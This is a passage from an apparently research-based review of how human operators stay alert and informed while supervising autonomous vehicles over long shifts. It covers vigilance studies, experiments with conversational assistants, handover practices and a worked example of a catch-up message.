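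The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities, where they kept encountering situations they were not prepared for. A company can prepare a clear question for a dark traffic light or a school bus, but in an unfamiliar situation the car may not be able to produce the right question, and the agent will have to work out more of the scene from the video.

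## Can messages keep an operator informed over hours?

A remote agent who responds to a request from an autonomous car usually has to concentrate for only a few seconds, but someone who supervises a survey or a patrol may have to stay ready for a whole shift in which almost nothing happens. People find this difficult even when they try hard.

### How quickly attention fades

The Royal Air Force wanted to know how long its radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them, and Norman Mackworth studied this for them. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They caught about 85% of these jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and about 74% in the second, with little further decline. Later researchers found that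 performance could fall within ten minutes when signals were hard to see.

Researchers have explained the decline in several ways, which lead to different predictions about messages:

| Explanation | Why performance falls | What it predicts about messages |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Watching for rare signals is hard work and uses up attention faster than it recovers. | Alerts that take over some of the watching should help, but extra conversation should do harm. |
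| Underload | Too little happens to keep people alert or make the effort seem worthwhile. | Any engaging conversation should help, even one about football. |
| Mind-wandering | Attention drifts from the task to private thoughts. | Messages about the mission should bring it back, at least briefly. Other conversation may draw it further away. |

There is evidence for both depletion and underload. *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023) cites studies in which brain activity declined during long periods of watching, as the depletion account predicts. It also describes a 2002 driving experiment by Matthews and Desmond in which tired people drove worse only when the driving was easy. Apparently they could still drive well but had stopped making the effort.

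The display may also contribute to the decline. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) contrasts two views. Peter Hancock attributes the decline to laboratory displays that bore people and leave them with no control. Joel Warm and his colleagues expected automation to cause it however good the display was, because automation leaves operators to monitor the system. A 2005 experiment by Warm's group found such a decline in a drone task.

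Halfway through the watch, some of Mackworth's participants got a telephone call asking them to do even better, and their performance recovered for a while. The call gave no information about the dial, so it must have made them more alert or more willing to try. The recovery is hard to explain if their attention was simply used up. Mackworth also largely prevented the decline by telling people whether they had caught each signal, but a real system can give this feedback only for events it has detected itself.

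### Four hours with four vehicles

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) tested people for four hours on a task much closer to real supervision. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Thirty-nine people took part, three to a room, but software failures left usable data from only 30. Their average age was 23, and 43% had military experience.

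Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The vehicles planned their own routes and took almost an hour to cross the map. There were four targets, and a new one became detectable each hour. The software prompted participants to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants could also use the internet, read, eat and talk to one another.

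People spent 11.4% of their time using the controls, whichever schedule they had, though the required work took only 1.9%. Those who used the controls more found targets sooner, but their vehicles tracked targets less well, probably because the extra instructions interrupted the automatic planner. Operators who intervene to stay engaged can therefore disrupt automation that was working well.

Researchers used video to classify what people were doing. "Divided" attention meant watching the display while doing something else, such as eating.

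| | Full attention | Divided attention | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 people | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| Top eight | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| Winner | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| Runner-up | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Sixth place | 21% | 9% | 70% |

Judging from the published differences between hours, people gave the display their full attention for about 46% of the first hour, 34% of the second, 27% of the third and 29% of the fourth. Yet as the session went on, they generally responded faster to events that the system announced, perhaps because they had practised. Quick responses to alerts are therefore poor evidence that someone has been following the mission.

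The runner-up spent about two hours in a political debate with another participant. He looked back at his display about once every 86 seconds. Whenever he did, the other debater looked at a project on her laptop instead of her own mission, and she did not finish among the top eight.

In the experiment covered by MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, people who gave the display more attention tended to score somewhat better, though the correlation of 0.37 narrowly missed statistical significance. The most attentive of the top eight scored highest. The article reported that people performed better with a little distraction, but the experiment does not show this, because nobody was assigned to be more or less distracted. The runner-up shows that someone can do well while distracted if they look back often enough. The software made this easier by opening a window whenever a vehicle found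 a target.

All the participants received typed messages from a simulated command centre. A tone announced each message, and the chat box flashed until the participant clicked on it. Some messages gave information about targets, while others asked questions such as how many targets the operator had found. People answered 89% of the questions correctly and took an average of 19 seconds. Hart treats these answers as a measure of awareness, but the targets were on the map, so people could look up at least some answers. The experiment had no comparison group without messages, so it cannot show whether the messages helped anyone stay aware.

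### Reminders to pay attention

The same laboratory then tested whether sounds could encourage the runner-up's habit of looking back. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* reports a 2012 experiment by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues in which nine students each did two four-hour sessions. In one session, they heard chimes through wireless headphones at a varying rate. The chimes gave no information about the mission.

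The chimes made no significant difference to performance or attention. Participants gave the display their full attention 64% of the time and were distracted only 12% of the time, so there was little to improve. Some participants found the chimes confusing because they were already watching the display.

The most distracted participant paid more attention when chimes were more frequent. His score was above the group's average with chimes and below it without them, which the researchers took as a sign that chimes can help distracted people. But he scored lower with chimes than without them. Practice may explain this, since he heard the chimes in his first session, and one person's results are not enough to separate the effect of practice from that of the chimes.

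Ships have a similar device called a watch alarm. If the officer on the bridge does not press a button or otherwise respond every few minutes, the alarm sounds on the bridge and then alerts a colleague elsewhere on the ship. A response shows that the officer is awake, but not that they have noticed another vessel.

### Long watches at work

In Project Horizon, a European study whose results came out in 2012, ships' officers kept watch in simulators for a week, and some fell asleep on duty. According to MIT News, shifts on the Predator, a US military drone, could last up to 12 hours, and a crew might watch one location for days, weeks or months. Mkrtchyan and colleagues quote a Predator pilot who described 90% of the work as "sheer boredom".

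People can miss messages even when they are awake. In 2009, Northwest Airlines flight 188 flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis while its two pilots were using laptops and discussing work schedules. They missed radio calls for more than an hour and did not answer text messages from the airline. They realised where they were only after a flight attendant called to ask when they would land. The call may have got their attention because the question needed an answer, or because the intercom was harder to miss. An interface should therefore resend a critical message by other means until someone responds.

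On the Southampton submarine's five-week voyage, hours of silence were normal, so its operators did not have to watch continuously, but they had difficulty remembering and interpreting what had happened between contacts. None of these accounts of real work includes a test comparing what operators knew at the beginning of a shift with what they knew late in it.

### Does conversation keep people alert?

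A conversation might make someone more alert, tell them more about the situation or help them respond better. Experiments with drivers have found some of these benefits without the others.

In *Driven to Discussion* (2018), Large, Burnett and colleagues had 23 people drive along a simulated motorway for two half-hour periods in the afternoon. In one period, a talking assistant called Vid, played by an actor, chatted with them about appointments, shopping and traffic. People rated their sleepiness at 2.9 on a seven-point scale after driving with Vid, compared with 3.9 after driving without it. They also kept their position in the lane better with Vid.

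They also seemed to respond earlier to a pedestrian walking from behind a parked car toward the road. Those who had driven with Vid eased off the accelerator well before they reached the car, while the others, on average, did so only after passing it. The pedestrian appeared only in each person's second drive, which left too few people in each condition for a proper statistical test. The participants also drove manually throughout, so they were never out of the loop in the way a supervisor can be.

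*Fatigue In The Automated Vehicle* (Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby, 2014) included automated driving. The 2023 article appears to analyse the same experiment, in which 180 drivers did a simulated trip with no automation, automatic speed control or full automation. Some answered trivia questions or talked on the phone during the trip. Everyone drove manually for the last five minutes, when a slow vehicle pulled out in front of them.

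In the 2014 experiment, trivia and phone conversation reduced fatigue and helped those who were steering stay in their lane, but did not make anyone brake faster in the emergency. The benefit may have ended with the conversation. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, however, texting or talking during automated driving kept drivers from braking more slowly afterward. Another team found that a quiz made drivers brake faster but feel no less sleepy.

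A conversation about the road might help more than trivia because it also gives the driver information. Mahajan, Large and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the effectiveness of a digital Voice Assistant to maintain driver alertness* (2021). Their 24 participants each did two simulated drives with 25 minutes of automation. On one drive, a voice assistant spoke about every three minutes, offering traffic news, directions and music. It also warned them of a new speed limit and a pedestrian crossing before they had to take over.

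Six people nodded off without the assistant and none with it. In the last minute before the takeover request, people using the assistant looked more at the road, the mirror and the traffic signals. After the request, they took hold of the wheel sooner but reached the pedals later, so the time until they were fully ready to drive did not change significantly.

Mahajan and colleagues interpreted the extra glances as a sign of better awareness in *Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant*, which appears to analyse the same drives. Their statistical model also linked the assistant to a 39% higher likelihood of a timely takeover, but the direct comparison of the two drives found no reliable difference in overall takeover time, which weakens that evidence. Glances also do not directly measure what drivers knew.

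People who talked more to the assistant put their hands on the wheel 1.33 seconds sooner than those who talked less, but they were no more alert. Participants chose how much to talk, so those who talked more may already have been quicker to react or more motivated. One participant said that the assistant helped only while it was talking and that relying on it then made them drowsier. The language-model experiment by Cockram and colleagues also studied alertness, not knowledge of the traffic.

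These results fit the underload account best, since even trivia relieved fatigue. A conversational interface could therefore keep a bored operator awake without improving their knowledge of the mission. Keeping them awake is still useful, but an operator who feels alert may wrongly assume they are up to date.

### Catching up after an absence

Nobody can watch for 12 hours without a break, so an interface also has to help people who have missed something. Returning operators often fail to spot differences between the current display and the one they left. Some changes leave no trace on the display, such as a sensor failing for a minute and then recovering.

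A complete event log records such changes but can take a long time to read, since one entry every two minutes produces 360 in a 12-hour shift. Replaying the missed period at high speed seems easier. Mark St. John, Harvey Smallman and a colleague tested high-speed replay in 2005 with people monitoring aircraft on a naval display. They also tested a version of the display that listed the significant changes and linked each to its aircraft.

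People recovered from interruptions much better with the change list than with the replay. During a replay, they still had to spot the important changes among many moving aircraft while the live situation kept changing. St. John and Smallman later recommended that software detect changes automatically, announce them unobtrusively, give an overview and provide details on request.

A timeline lets operators go straight to an event instead of watching everything in order. In 2014, Farzan Sasangohar, Stacey Scott and Mary Cummings tested an interactive timeline with people supervising a simulated team of drones. Those who had the timeline recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately. Like the naval experiments, this one used short interruptions, so it does not show how well a timeline would work after a night's absence.

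At a shift handover, the new operator has no earlier understanding of the situation to update, so they need more than a list of recent changes. They also need to know the plan, why the previous operator departed from it and what that person was worried about. Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on handovers. In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues reported on a programme at nine hospitals in which doctors going off duty described how ill each patient was, what needed doing and what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then summarised this back to them.

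Medical errors fell by 23%, but the programme also included training and other changes, so the handover messages may not account for the whole reduction. Having the incoming operator summarise the handover is still a good idea, because it can reveal a misunderstanding while the outgoing operator is still there to correct it.

### A message for a 20-minute absence

Suppose an operator leaves an underwater survey at 14:00 and returns at 14:20. A catch-up message might contain the following, with figures invented for the example:

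| Message | Why it is included |
|---|---|
| "Decide by 14:40 whether to cancel leg 6 to save charge." | This is the only item with a deadline, and the operator may be called away again before reading further. |
| "Since 14:05, a current has slowed the vehicle from 0.7 to 0.5 m/s. Leg 3 should end at 14:40, not 14:30." | The old figures help the operator correct what they remember, and the cause makes a propeller fault less likely. |
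| "If the current holds, the vehicle will reach the recovery point with 8% charge. The plan requires 10%." | This explains why a decision is necessary and states the assumption behind the forecast. |
| "The height sensor failed for 40 seconds at 14:09, then recovered." | The current display looks normal, but a second failure would now be more worrying. |
| "Still open: the test photograph you requested at 13:55 has not arrived." | The operator may have forgotten the request during the break. |
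| "Last data received at 14:16. The vehicle may have moved 120 m since then." | The operator needs to know that the picture is four minutes old. |
| "No other alarms in the data received." | The operator can stop looking for other reported faults, but knows that some data may be missing. |

The new finishing time comes from the distance left. At 14:00, the vehicle had 1,260 metres of leg 3 to go, which would take 30 minutes at 0.7 metres per second. It covered 210 metres before the current slowed it, so:

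remaining time = (1,260 − 210) ÷ 0.5 = 2,100 seconds = 35 minutes

The message leaves out routine depth readings and waypoints, which the operator can find in the log. Reading the message takes about half a minute, whereas a replay at ten times normal speed would take two minutes.

For a new operator, the message would also have to explain why leg 6 matters and who may approve cancelling it. For an operator returning after several hours, it should group related events. If a sensor fails five times in an hour, one line saying that the sensor is getting worse is more useful than five separate entries.

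### Short trials and long missions

Experiments on talking and texting agents have mostly been much shorter than the missions they are supposed to help with:

| Evidence | Length of session | Main limitation for long missions |
|---|---|---|
| MIRIAM, Robb and colleagues | Each hour of the mission took 7.5 minutes | No group without chat, and hardly any quiet periods |
| Bogg's experiments with spoken messages | 10 or 11 minutes per trial | Ended before attention would usually have faded much |
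| Cooke and colleagues' drone crews | Up to 40 minutes per mission | Crews were busy throughout |
| Mahajan and colleagues' voice assistant | 25 minutes of automation | No direct test of what drivers knew |
| Gershon and colleagues' trivia game (2009) | 140 minutes | Manual driving, and questions unrelated to it |
| Mkrtchyan and colleagues' chimes | Two sessions of four hours | Sounds carried no information |
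| Hart's vehicle simulation | Four hours | Everyone received messages |

None of these experiments compared operators with and without conversational updates for more than an hour and then tested what they knew. The trivia game reduced the decline in driving performance during a long, monotonous drive, so conversation may help for more than a few minutes, but the game did not involve keeping anyone informed about a mission.

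It is unclear whether short trials overstate or understate how much messages help over a full shift. Messages might help more over several hours because attention declines more, or less because the novelty wears off and operators learn to wait for the next message instead of checking for themselves. In Hart's simulation, attention fell most between the first and second hours, so a 40-minute trial would have ended before most of the decline.

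A longer trial would require many hours of testing because a realistic mission might contain only one serious failure. If half of operators notice the failure without updates and three-quarters notice it with them, an experiment would need about 58 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Four-hour sessions would add up to 464 hours of testing, and each would still cover only a third of a 12-hour shift.
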